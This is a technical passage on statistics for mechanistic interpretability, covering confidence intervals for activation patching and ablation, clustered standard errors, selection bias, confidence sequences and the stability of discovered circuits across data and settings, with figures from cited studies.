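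A fairer comparison would use a higher target or many more candidates, with decoys that suit sparse latents. The two methods could still disagree without either being wrong. A latent may predict the label even though ablating it changes nothing. Ablating one of two near-copies may also harm the output, even though each adds little information beyond the other.

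## Standard errors and confidence intervals for patching and ablation

Correcting for multiple testing helps a researcher decide which heads or latents to report, but it doesn't show how large their effects are. Each effect needs an estimate with a confidence interval, and the interval means little until the researcher states what the estimate averages over. Asiaee writes every patching or ablation score as an average over two stated distributions, one over the inputs the claim is about and one over the interventions, including the source of the replacement activations. A claim about more than one model needs a third distribution, over random seeds, because the same training procedure produces a different network with a different seed.

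With fixed weights, the same prompt and replacement activation always give the same output, apart from tiny rounding errors, so repeating a run adds no information. If a researcher runs 100 prompts ten times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent observations, the standard error will be about a third of its proper value.

The uncertainty in an estimate comes from whatever the researcher sampled, because a different sample could have given a different estimate. In the table below, a prompt pair is a clean prompt and its corrupted version, and a donor is an input that supplies replacement activations.

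| Claim | Unit to resample | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The head matters for prompts built from this template | Prompt pair | Template and network |
| The head matters for this task, however someone words it | Template, with all its prompts | Network |
| The head matters under ablation with values from random inputs | Prompt and donor | Network |
| Networks trained this way develop such a head | Training seed | Training data and procedure |

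Variation between donors is easy to overlook. If the researcher draws a new donor for every prompt, the ordinary standard error covers variation in both donors and prompts. If she uses one donor for all 100 prompts, that donor's quirks affect every measurement, and adding prompts won't reveal them. For the last claim in the table, as in Parra's comparison of language models, the sample size is the number of trained networks.

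### Paired effects and sample size

An ablation effect is a difference between two runs on the same prompt. The researcher should calculate that difference for each prompt first and then find the standard error of the differences, as in the earlier example of one attention head. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an equivalent formula that shows what pairing gains. If A and B are the two runs and r is the correlation between their scores, then

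SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

In the example, the drop in preference averaged 0.30 over 100 prompts, with a standard error of 0.12. Suppose the preference has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts, both with and without the head, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.92. Each run's average then has a standard error of 0.3. A researcher who ignored the pairing would leave out the covariance term and get a standard error of 0.42 for the drop. She would need 12.5 times as many prompts to bring it down to 0.12.

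To choose a sample size, she can ask how many prompts would make the 95% interval extend no more than 10% of the mean effect on either side:

n = (1.96 × standard deviation / (0.1 × mean))²

She needs about 96 prompts if the standard deviation of the effect across prompts is half the mean, and about 384 if it equals the mean. In the example, the standard deviation of the head's effect is four times the mean, so measuring the effect that precisely would take more than 6,100 prompts, even though 100 were enough to suggest that it isn't zero.

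Published figures for GPT-2 small are near the lower end of this range. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompt pairs for the Mary-and-John task. When they replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit with values from corrupted prompts, the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 ± 0.14 (a 95% interval). Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68 ± 0.15. About 90 pairs would have been enough to estimate the first effect to within 10%, and about 170 the second. Effects of single heads are often much smaller relative to their variation.

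Repeated runs do help if the outcome depends on text that the model samples at random, such as whether it refuses a request after an ablation. They average out the randomness in the answers, but not the variation between prompts. In an example of Miller's, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling four answers per question halves the variance of the average score, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for the accuracy of one model that solves half of them. Comparing two models on the same problems and averaging over repeated answers gives a standard error of 1–2 points for the difference between them. Most patching experiments avoid sampling noise by reading the scores of the candidate answers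 directly from the network.

### Prompts from the same template

Researchers often generate prompts by filling names and places into a few templates. Two prompts from one template resemble each other more than two from different templates, so 500 prompts contain less information than 500 independent ones. With m prompts per template and a correlation ρ between the effects of prompts that share a template, the effective sample size is

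n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 500 prompts split evenly across 10 templates, with a within-template correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the prompts are as informative as about 46 independent ones. The true standard error is 3.3 times the naive one. Writing more prompts from the same templates would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 50 independent prompts. Spreading the 500 prompts over 50 templates would raise the effective number to about 179.

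The researcher doesn't have to know the correlation. Miller's clustered standard error for paired differences estimates its effect from the data:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over templates of (sum of deviations within the template)²)

A deviation is one prompt's effect minus the overall average. The clustered standard error is computed by summing the deviations within each template and then squaring each sum, so it grows when prompts from the same template deviate in the same direction, while unrelated deviations largely cancel. With equal numbers of prompts per template, the result is almost the same as averaging the effects within each template and treating those averages as the data.

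The adjustment can be large. When Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated survey respondents came from only 57 to 120 distinct prompts, and resampling the prompts instead of the respondents made the intervals 2.27 times as wide at the median. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent, and it cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small. These figures come from tests of whole models, but the arithmetic is the same for an ablation effect.

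Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for ratios, products and other quantities without a convenient formula. A cluster bootstrap for ten templates works as follows:

1. Draw ten templates at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every prompt from each template drawn, with all its runs.
3. Recalculate the effect.
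4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses this method for steering experiments, which push a model's activations in a chosen direction at several strengths. Each draw includes a question's results at every strength, because those results all depend on the same question. The estimate is a product of two regression coefficients, so its distribution may be far from normal.

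With few clusters, the bootstrap intervals are too narrow. If the template averages are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time with ten templates and about 85% with five. Raising the number of repetitions from 1,000 to 10,000 doesn't fix this, since every repetition reuses the same few templates. For a simple average, it is better to take one number per template and use the t distribution, which widens the interval from 1.96 standard errors on either side to 2.26 for ten templates and 2.78 for five. The researcher can also run the sign-flip test, reversing the signs of all of a template's effects together. Five templates allow only 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

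*PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that call software tools, resamples 10,000 times but has only 19 families of scenarios to draw from. It widens the intervals for 18 comparisons so that there should be 95% confidence that all of them hold. Each interval can then miss the true value no more than 0.28% of the time, and having few clusters distorts percentiles that extreme the most. Assuming normality, each interval would actually miss about 0.9% of the time, and the chance of at least one miss among the 18 could reach 17%. The study is still right to resample families, because resampling individual responses would have exaggerated its precision much more.

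### The share of the gap restored

Patching results often appear as a share. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt with one activation copied from the clean run and calculates

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it restored all of it. The share is easier to compare across tasks than a raw difference, but it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted scores are close.

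| Prompt | Clean–corrupted gap | Amount restored | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 400% |

The average of the three shares is 167%, almost entirely because of the third prompt, where the corruption barely changed the score. Dividing the total restored by the total gap gives 3.9/7.1, or 55%. If the third patch had moved the score by 0.4 in the other direction, the average share would have been −100% and the ratio of totals 44%.

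The two calculations have different estimands. An average of ratios counts every prompt equally, while a ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts with a large gap. For most claims about a component, the ratio of averages is the safer choice. Its standard error is approximately

SE = (standard deviation of (restored − R × gap)) / (√n × average gap)

where R is the estimated ratio. With 100 prompts, an average gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, it is 0.03. The approximation fails if the average gap is itself uncertain enough to be near zero. In that case the researcher should report the raw effect.

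Asiaee instead limits each prompt's share to the range from 0 to 1. This prevents extreme values and allows the betting methods described below, but it also changes the estimand. Suppose a component has no effect on average, and its share varies normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Setting the negative values to zero gives it an average recovery of 8%. Capping the share at 1 similarly hides patches that overshoot.

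Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) set out unusually detailed rules for such confidence intervals in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave language models strings of the letters B and C and measured how much the models' preference between two answer words changed when the string went from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs. They then ablated selected attention heads and measured how much of this change disappeared.

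Li and colleagues resample distinct pairs of strings, with one string for each count. Three of their four arrangements, such as all the Bs first, allow only one string per count, so they report no interval for these, even though the software ran the strings many times. For strings in random order, their method of choosing eight heads had an advantage of 0.039 over a simpler ranking on their combined score, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.065. The advantages for the other three arrangements were between 0.006 and 0.031 and apply only to the particular strings tested.

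Li and colleagues also set rules for small denominators. In each bootstrap repetition, they resample the clean, ablated and patched results together, and for normalised scores they discard any repetition in which the original change in preference is below 0.01. Another ratio compares heads selected on the letter strings with heads selected on ordinary-language questions, with both sets tested on ordinary-language questions. Its denominator is the advantage of the question-selected heads over random heads. They calculate this ratio only if that advantage exceeds 0.05 and the original change in preference is at least 0.01, and they omit its confidence interval if more than 5% of the repetitions fail either condition.

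In GPT-2, 9 of 12 test conditions met the requirements, and three of those nine had their intervals removed. The published figure of 0.438 is the average of the nine ratios, so it describes only conditions in which the heads selected on ordinary language clearly did better than random ones. The thresholds prevent absurd ratios, but readers need to know how many cases the thresholds removed, which Li and colleagues report for each model.

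The intervals also treat the selected heads and the donor activations as fixed. The bootstrap doesn't repeat the search for heads, so the intervals reflect how precisely the experiment measured the effect of these particular heads. Another sample of prompts might have led to different heads, since discovered circuits can vary considerably with the data.

### Effects chosen because they were large

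Chance usually inflates the measured effect of a head that stands out in a search. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has a real effect and each measured drop has a standard error of 0.12. If the errors are independent and normal, the largest measured drop will average about 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 in the single-head example. An ordinary confidence interval around that drop would usually exclude zero.

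Strict thresholds make the overestimation worse for heads that do matter. With 100 prompts, a head whose true drop is 0.30 needs a measured drop of at least 0.43 to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 144 tests. It will pass about 14% of the time, and when it does, the measured drop will average 0.49.

The simplest remedy is to search on one set of prompts and estimate the effect on another. The chance variation that made the selected head's effect look large in the first set does not carry over to the second, so the new estimate is not too high on average, and an ordinary confidence interval is valid for whichever head the search picked. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should keep all prompts from the same template in the same set. Otherwise the second set will share the first set's quirks.

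Splitting the data in half makes the final interval about 1.4 times as wide as one from all the data and reduces the power of the search. Alternatively, one can use all the prompts for both the search and the final interval, and widen the intervals for all 144 heads so that the confidence level applies to all of them jointly. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval is the estimate ±3.58 standard errors, which is 1.8 times the usual width. The winning head's interval keeps its coverage, but the estimate at its center is still biased upward.

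*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) proposes a scanner that checks whether someone has removed a model's safety training, but it doesn't split the data. The scanner runs 16 pairs of prompts, such as a request for help building an explosive device and one for help building a birdhouse, and computes the difference between the average activations of the harmful and harmless prompts. It then uses the same prompts to measure how far apart the two groups lie along that direction, in units of their typical standard deviation (σ), and picks the layer with the greatest separation. A model passes if the separation exceeds 3.5σ.

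The same 16 pairs determine the direction, the layer and the final score. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 8.37σ, which is above its own 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64σ to 7.95σ. Messenger attributes this to choosing a direction that suits the sample. Across 14 models and three safety concepts, the median interval was 3.36σ wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark.

Choosing a direction this way can produce a separation even when there is no real difference. Suppose the activations for two sets of 16 prompts come from the same distribution and vary equally and independently along 100 directions. The averages of the two sets will still differ by chance, and the separation along the line that joins them will be about 3.5σ, which is also the scanner's pass mark. The inflation in Messenger's data must be smaller, because two models without safety training scored only 0.69σ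 and 0.48σ on the same prompts.

Those two scores lie slightly below their own intervals, which begin at 0.76σ and 0.52σ. An upward bias in the original estimates can't explain that, so the intervals are suspect. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the estimate. By that standard, only two of the seven instruction-tuned models would pass on harmful content. This is more cautious, but every resample still comes from the 16 pairs used to choose the direction and layer. Choosing both on one set of pairs and measuring the separation on another would remove this problem.

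When the search can't be separated from the estimate, a researcher can at least test the whole procedure. For the strings in random order, Li and colleagues reran their entire search for heads 99 times, each time randomly swapping the high-count and low-count labels within pairs. None of the reruns did as well as the original, which gives p = 1/100. They require at least eight distinct pairs for this test, and the other three arrangements had fewer, so it too was unavailable for them.

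### Intervals that allow for watching the results

The intervals so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If she watches the results and stops when they look convincing, she needs a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each prompt, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. She can then stop after any prompt, for any reason.

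Asiaee compares two ways of building one for scores between 0 and 1. The simpler starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which for a fixed number of prompts gives a 95% interval of

average ± √(log(2/0.05) / (2n))

With this formula, 738 prompts are enough for a half-width of 0.05. To allow for checking the results repeatedly as prompts are added, Asiaee divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes, with a smaller share for each later one. At 2,000 prompts, this raises the half-width from 0.03 to 0.07.

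The other method uses the imaginary betting behind e-values. For every possible average m, a bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the true average is something else. The interval after n prompts contains each m whose bettor has less than $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the interval ever excludes the true average is at most 5%.

The width of Hoeffding's interval depends only on the number of prompts, so it is the same for scores that all lie near 0.97 as for scores split evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor can take advantage of consistent scores. At the largest stake Asiaee allows, each score of 0.97 multiplies the wealth of someone betting against a mean of 0.90 by 1 + 0.5 × (0.97 − 0.90) = 1.035. After 87 such scores, the bettor's wealth has grown by a factor of about 20.

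Asiaee used both methods to measure how much of GPT-2 small's clean behaviour several circuits restored on the Mary-and-John task. The table gives the number of prompt pairs needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95. The limit was 2,000 pairs.

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | At least 0.90, Hoeffding | At least 0.90, betting | At least 0.95, betting |
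|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

For the largest circuit, betting reduced the number of pairs needed to reach 0.90 by a factor of 18. Asiaee reports reductions by factors of 10 to 30 across the experiments. With Hoeffding's method, none of the circuits reached 0.95 within the limit. After 2,000 pairs, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 on either side of the average, compared with 0.07 for Hoeffding's.

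The narrow intervals also show how little the circuits differ. Three heads recovered almost as much as 13, and seven heads recovered slightly less than three heads did. To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends running both on the same prompts and building a confidence sequence for the difference. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one compressed network disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than another did. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the Hoeffding method and 1.6 with the betting method, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

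To test the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a researcher who checks the interval after every ten observations, up to 2,000, and stops as soon as it excludes a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time and the Hoeffding intervals 100% of the time. A researcher who checked ordinary 95% intervals 200 times would wrongly exclude the true value at some point in roughly 40% of experiments.

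A researcher may also want to focus on interventions that seem likely to make the circuit fail. A plain average would then underestimate the circuit's performance. Asiaee corrects this by always drawing some interventions from the original distribution and the rest from the targeted one, then weighting each result by the ratio of the intervention's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the mixture. The estimand stays the same, but the weights add noise. In one test, establishing a fidelity of 0.90 took 131 observations with targeted sampling and 64 without it. Showing that a poor abstraction fell below 0.70 took a median of 118 observations with targeted sampling that learned from earlier failures, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling.

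Researchers who use confidence sequences still need to choose the right unit. The betting argument requires the expected value of the next score to equal the true average, whatever the earlier results. This condition fails if the claim covers all wordings of a task and the next prompt comes from a template the researcher has already used. She should draw a new template each time or treat each template's average as one observation.

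### Proofs that cover a whole range of inputs

A confidence interval for average recovery doesn't rule out failures on individual prompts. An average of 0.97 could mean complete failure on 3% of prompts and full recovery on the rest. Testing 300 random prompts without finding a failure rules out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but sampling can't show that there are no failures.

For small networks, a proof can bound a circuit's error over an infinite set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) considers every image that differs from a given one by no more than a fixed amount. It joins a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. A verification program then bounds the difference between their outputs and removes a component from the circuit only if it can prove that the difference stays within a chosen tolerance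 for all of these images.

They compared these circuits with ones that a similar search had found by checking only sample images. Depending on the dataset, 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the range, while all the proved circuits did so by construction. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons on handwritten digits compared with 12.6 for the sampled circuits. They also proved similar guarantees for replacement activations. Of the circuits found using only zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% remained accurate over a continuous range of replacement values.

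On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks and acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

A proof and a confidence interval also cover different inputs. The proof holds for every slight alteration of particular images but not for a new photograph, while the interval describes the average over new inputs from the same source. For a language model, the proof would be harder to interpret, because most small changes to a word's embedding do not correspond to any other word. Proving that a circuit tolerates them would not show that it works on a paraphrase.

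### A different ablation is a different estimand

Neither kind of guarantee carries over to another type of ablation. If one researcher uses mean ablation and another uses zero ablation, their intervals estimate different quantities, so using more prompts will narrow both intervals without making them converge on the same value.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation: the replacement value, the size of the components, whether to intervene on components or their connections, which token positions to change, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the published circuit studies that the paper compares make the same six choices.

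Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a head's measured importance can depend heavily on whether they repair a corrupted run or damage a clean one. One example is head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), which helps to copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task. Inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run raised the preference for the right name by 2.575, while inserting its corrupted activation into a clean run lowered the preference by only 0.294. The first method ranked the head first among all 144, and the second ranked it twelfth.

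The difference of −2.281 is an interaction, which measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing:

effect of damaging = effect of repairing + interaction

This head contributes much less when the other heads are also processing the clean prompt. Interactions also explain why replacing the whole network's activations did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the preference for the right name by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

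The choice of corrupted prompt matters for the same reason. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, damaging heads and repairing them gave nearly the same ranking of heads in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.92. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One head that ranked second of 144 with three unrelated names fell outside the top 26 when the names were swapped, because it responds to a repeated name, and swapping the names keeps the repetition.

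A researcher can still repeat the measurement under several types of ablation, each with its own interval, to show how far a conclusion depends on the method. Li and colleagues kept their selected heads fixed and tried eight combinations of ablation and patching. Every combination removed at least 81% of the change in preference for strings with all the Bs first, and at least 52% for strings with all the Cs first. Li and colleagues report no interval for these minimums. The eight combinations were chosen deliberately, so they are not a random sample from a wider population of methods.

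## How far a discovered circuit depends on the data and settings

Researchers calculate a confidence interval for a circuit's faithfulness after the search has finished, so the interval applies only to the set of edges that the search found. To find out whether another sample of prompts would lead to the same edges, they have to repeat the search.

Many automated searches score the effect of every edge on each prompt, average each edge's scores over the prompts, and keep the edges whose average passes a cut-off. Because of the cut-off, a tiny change in the data can produce a different graph. Suppose the cut-off is 0.100, and an edge has a true average effect of 0.102 with a standard deviation across prompts of 0.051. With 100 prompts the standard error is about 0.005, so the edge will pass in about 65% of samples. An edge with a true average of 0.120 will pass almost every time. If many edges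 lie near the cut-off, the search will keep a different set of them for each new sample of prompts. The circuit's faithfulness may hardly change, because swapping one weak edge for another of similar strength makes little difference.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much edge scores vary in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges by their count. They calculated the exact effect of each edge on each prompt for the Mary-and-John task and the greater-than task. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half the mean. For scores from attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, a signal-to-noise ratio below 1.

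That ratio applies to a single prompt, and averaging over 100 prompts reduces the noise tenfold. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, the standard error of the average is 15% of the mean, and the edge with a true average of 0.120 will pass about 87% of the time. Using more prompts would make the selection more consistent but would not remove any systematic error in the attribution-patching approximation.

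### Repeating the search on new data

In their main experiment, Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole circuit search on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts, on fresh datasets from the same source, and on paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using a form of attribution patching that averages the gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. The third task was subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

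They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index:

J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one of them

Suppose two circuits have 25 edges each and share 18. Each has seven edges of its own, so there are 32 distinct edges and the Jaccard index J is 18/32, or 0.56. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common.

The average overlap was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full network's. It averaged 0.440 for bootstrap samples, 0.300 for fresh datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases. The paraphrase averages are not directly comparable with the others because the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. The table gives the overlap for each task and model,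 with the circuit error in parentheses. It omits GPT-2 small on the greater-than task because the published figures do not include it.

| Task and model | Bootstrap samples | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| Mary-and-John, Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
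| Mary-and-John, Llama Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Subject–verb, Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Subject–verb, Llama Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |
| Subject–verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |

On the five combinations that had all three kinds of data, the average overlap was 0.43 for bootstrap samples, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The average errors were 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15 respectively, so circuits from paraphrased prompts were about as accurate as those from fresh datasets. The error for paraphrases had looked half as large only because its average left out the subject–verb task, on which the Llama circuits did very badly.

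The perfect overlap in the last row means little, because that circuit consists of a single edge. Without that row, only the Mary-and-John task compares GPT-2 small with the larger models, which is weak support for the conclusion that circuits become less stable as models grow.

The low overlap between bootstrap samples is harder to interpret. On average, a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. Its scores include the chance error in the original data plus further error from resampling. An edge whose true score lies two standard errors above the cut-off would pass in about 98% of fresh samples but only 92% of bootstrap samples, so some loss of overlap is expected.

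On the Mary-and-John task, the error of the Llama circuits was 0.66–0.69 with bootstrap samples but only 0.15–0.22 with fresh datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to explain this gap, and the original prompts probably differed from the fresh ones in number or content. The figure of 0.561 may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change if a researcher collected another dataset of the same kind.

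A circuit with an error of 0.69 gives a different answer from the network on more than two thirds of prompts, so two such circuits that disagree are not rival explanations of how the network does the task. On the same task, the Llama circuits from fresh datasets were more accurate and more alike. But overlap doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Llama's subject–verb circuits had an overlap of 0.80 across fresh datasets and an error of 0.77.

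### Changing the analysis settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, they tried seven combinations of scoring method, rule for combining the scores and type of replacement activation. They compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

On the greater-than task, the lowest overlap was 0.086, between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 that shared only three. The search that found 10 edges took the median of the scores and replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, while the search that found 28 took the sum and used average activations. A third search, which took the sum but used activations from corrupted prompts, found 16 edges. All 16 were among the 28, for an overlap of 0.57. Most of the drop to 0.086 therefore came with the switch from the sum to the median.

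The lowest overlap on the Mary-and-John task was 0.071, between a six-edge circuit and a nine-edge circuit that shared one edge. All seven circuits for this task had between 3 and 12 edges, and their errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The settings can therefore change the output of a search, but these results don't show that a network has several good circuits.

The Jaccard index also falls when circuits differ in size. In the ordinary Llama model, one setting produced a circuit of 448 edges for the Mary-and-John task. Its Jaccard index with the seven-edge median circuit was only 0.016, even though it contained all seven edges. When circuits differ in size, researchers should also report what share of the smaller circuit's edges appear in the larger one.

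Six of the seven greater-than circuits had errors of 0.19 or 0.20, and five of them, with between 10 and 23 edges, also had the same divergence from the network's output probabilities to two significant figures. The similar errors look like better evidence of several equally good explanations, but the five circuits could also match because none of their edges matter much. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a one-edge circuit had an error of 0.06, and a 21-edge circuit that didn't include that edge had an error of 0.05. One edge out of 32,491 is unlikely to carry out the whole task. The error of an empty circuit, with every edge ablated, would show how much of this performance comes from the selected edges.

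Some settings, such as the type of replacement activation, change the quantity being estimated, so the circuits may legitimately differ. Others change only how it is estimated. Exact patching and attribution patching estimate the same effects when applied to the same prompts with the same replacement activations, so any disagreement between them is estimation error. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the word embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. A circuit that appears only with weak noise may still be correct, but just for small corruptions.

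### Whether different edges can do the same job

Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits with different edges behave differently. Each of their prompts contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on Pythia's training data, and added a mixed control condition. Three independently drawn datasets for each condition in each of five models gave the 75 circuits mentioned earlier.

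The search method ACDC goes through the network edge by edge and removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. Each removal changes the network in which ACDC tests the next edge. If two edges can substitute for each other, removing either one makes the other more important, so a small difference early in the search can decide which one ACDC keeps.

The table shows the average overlap between circuits. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random edge sets of the same size, which is s/(2 − s) if each contains a share s of the network's edges.

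| Pythia model | Edges kept | Same band | Different bands | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

Switching to a different word-frequency band changed a circuit's edges only slightly more than repeating the search on the same band did, though the difference was statistically significant in every model. A researcher who ran the search only once per band would not have seen the variation between repeated searches, and might have concluded that the network has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

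The circuits differed much less in behaviour than in their edges. On a new dataset from its own band, a circuit's average accuracy was 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy on the dataset it came from. The team also added the edges that the search had selected for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from, so these edges were mostly not specialised. Separately, the team replaced activations for a prompt from one band with activations for a prompt from another. The four larger models then produced the second prompt's target word at least 94% of the time, within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for two prompts from the same band.

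These tests could have missed a real difference, so Makou and colleagues built a case where they knew one existed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can detect two mechanisms that are almost completely separate, but mechanisms that share most of their parts would be a harder test.

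A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits for different bands overlapped by 0.54 to 0.84, but edges selected for one band still helped nearly as much on the others.

Two details weaken the case that the circuits are fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words had 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words had only 71.7% accuracy on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges. Still, a researcher with only a circuit for common words would have missed edges that matter for rare ones. The searches also used 256 prompts for the two smallest models and only 64 for the largest, so some of the drop in overlap as models get larger may come from having less data.

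The results support the claim that different edge sets can do the same job. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with either a single mechanism that the search can return as different edge sets or several redundant pathways that each suffice, and that deciding between these would require ablating several circuits at once.

### Equal-sized circuits of unequal quality

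Geng and colleagues ran four search methods on each task, with 30 random seeds and 100 prompts per run, and made every circuit the same size as a published one. On the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks, each method returned 30 different circuits in 30 runs. These circuits have 963 and 235 edges respectively, and two count as different if a single edge changes, so they could still share most of their edges. On an acronym-completion task, where a circuit has eight attention heads, three of the methods each returned only four to six different circuits.

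Performance on new prompts is better evidence of whether the alternatives are equally good. On the greater-than task, the four methods' circuits averaged between 95.8% and 99.8% correct, compared with 99.7% for the published circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, agreement with the full network ranged from 85.6% for a method that learns which edges to keep to 98.1% for attribution patching with averaged gradients. The published circuit agreed 99.0% of the time. Some of these circuits are therefore clearly worse than others of the same size, and circuits that are interchangeable on one task may not be on another.

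As reported earlier, the more faithful of two circuits often did worse on new prompts. With resample ablation on the tasks from pretrained language models, the median loss in those cases was only 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300. The loss was five points or more in only 36 of 959 such cases.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ablation, which gives a circuit unfamiliar inputs from the rest of the network. They picked 100 persistent reversals and restored the original activations on some of the ablated edges. In 96 cases they found a set of edges whose restoration corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. However, they tried up to 50 sets per pair, and it would help to know how often such a search could overturn a correct ranking. They also note that their test concerns behaviour, so two circuits that pass it equally well may still work differently.

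### Selection frequencies, chance overlap and declared settings

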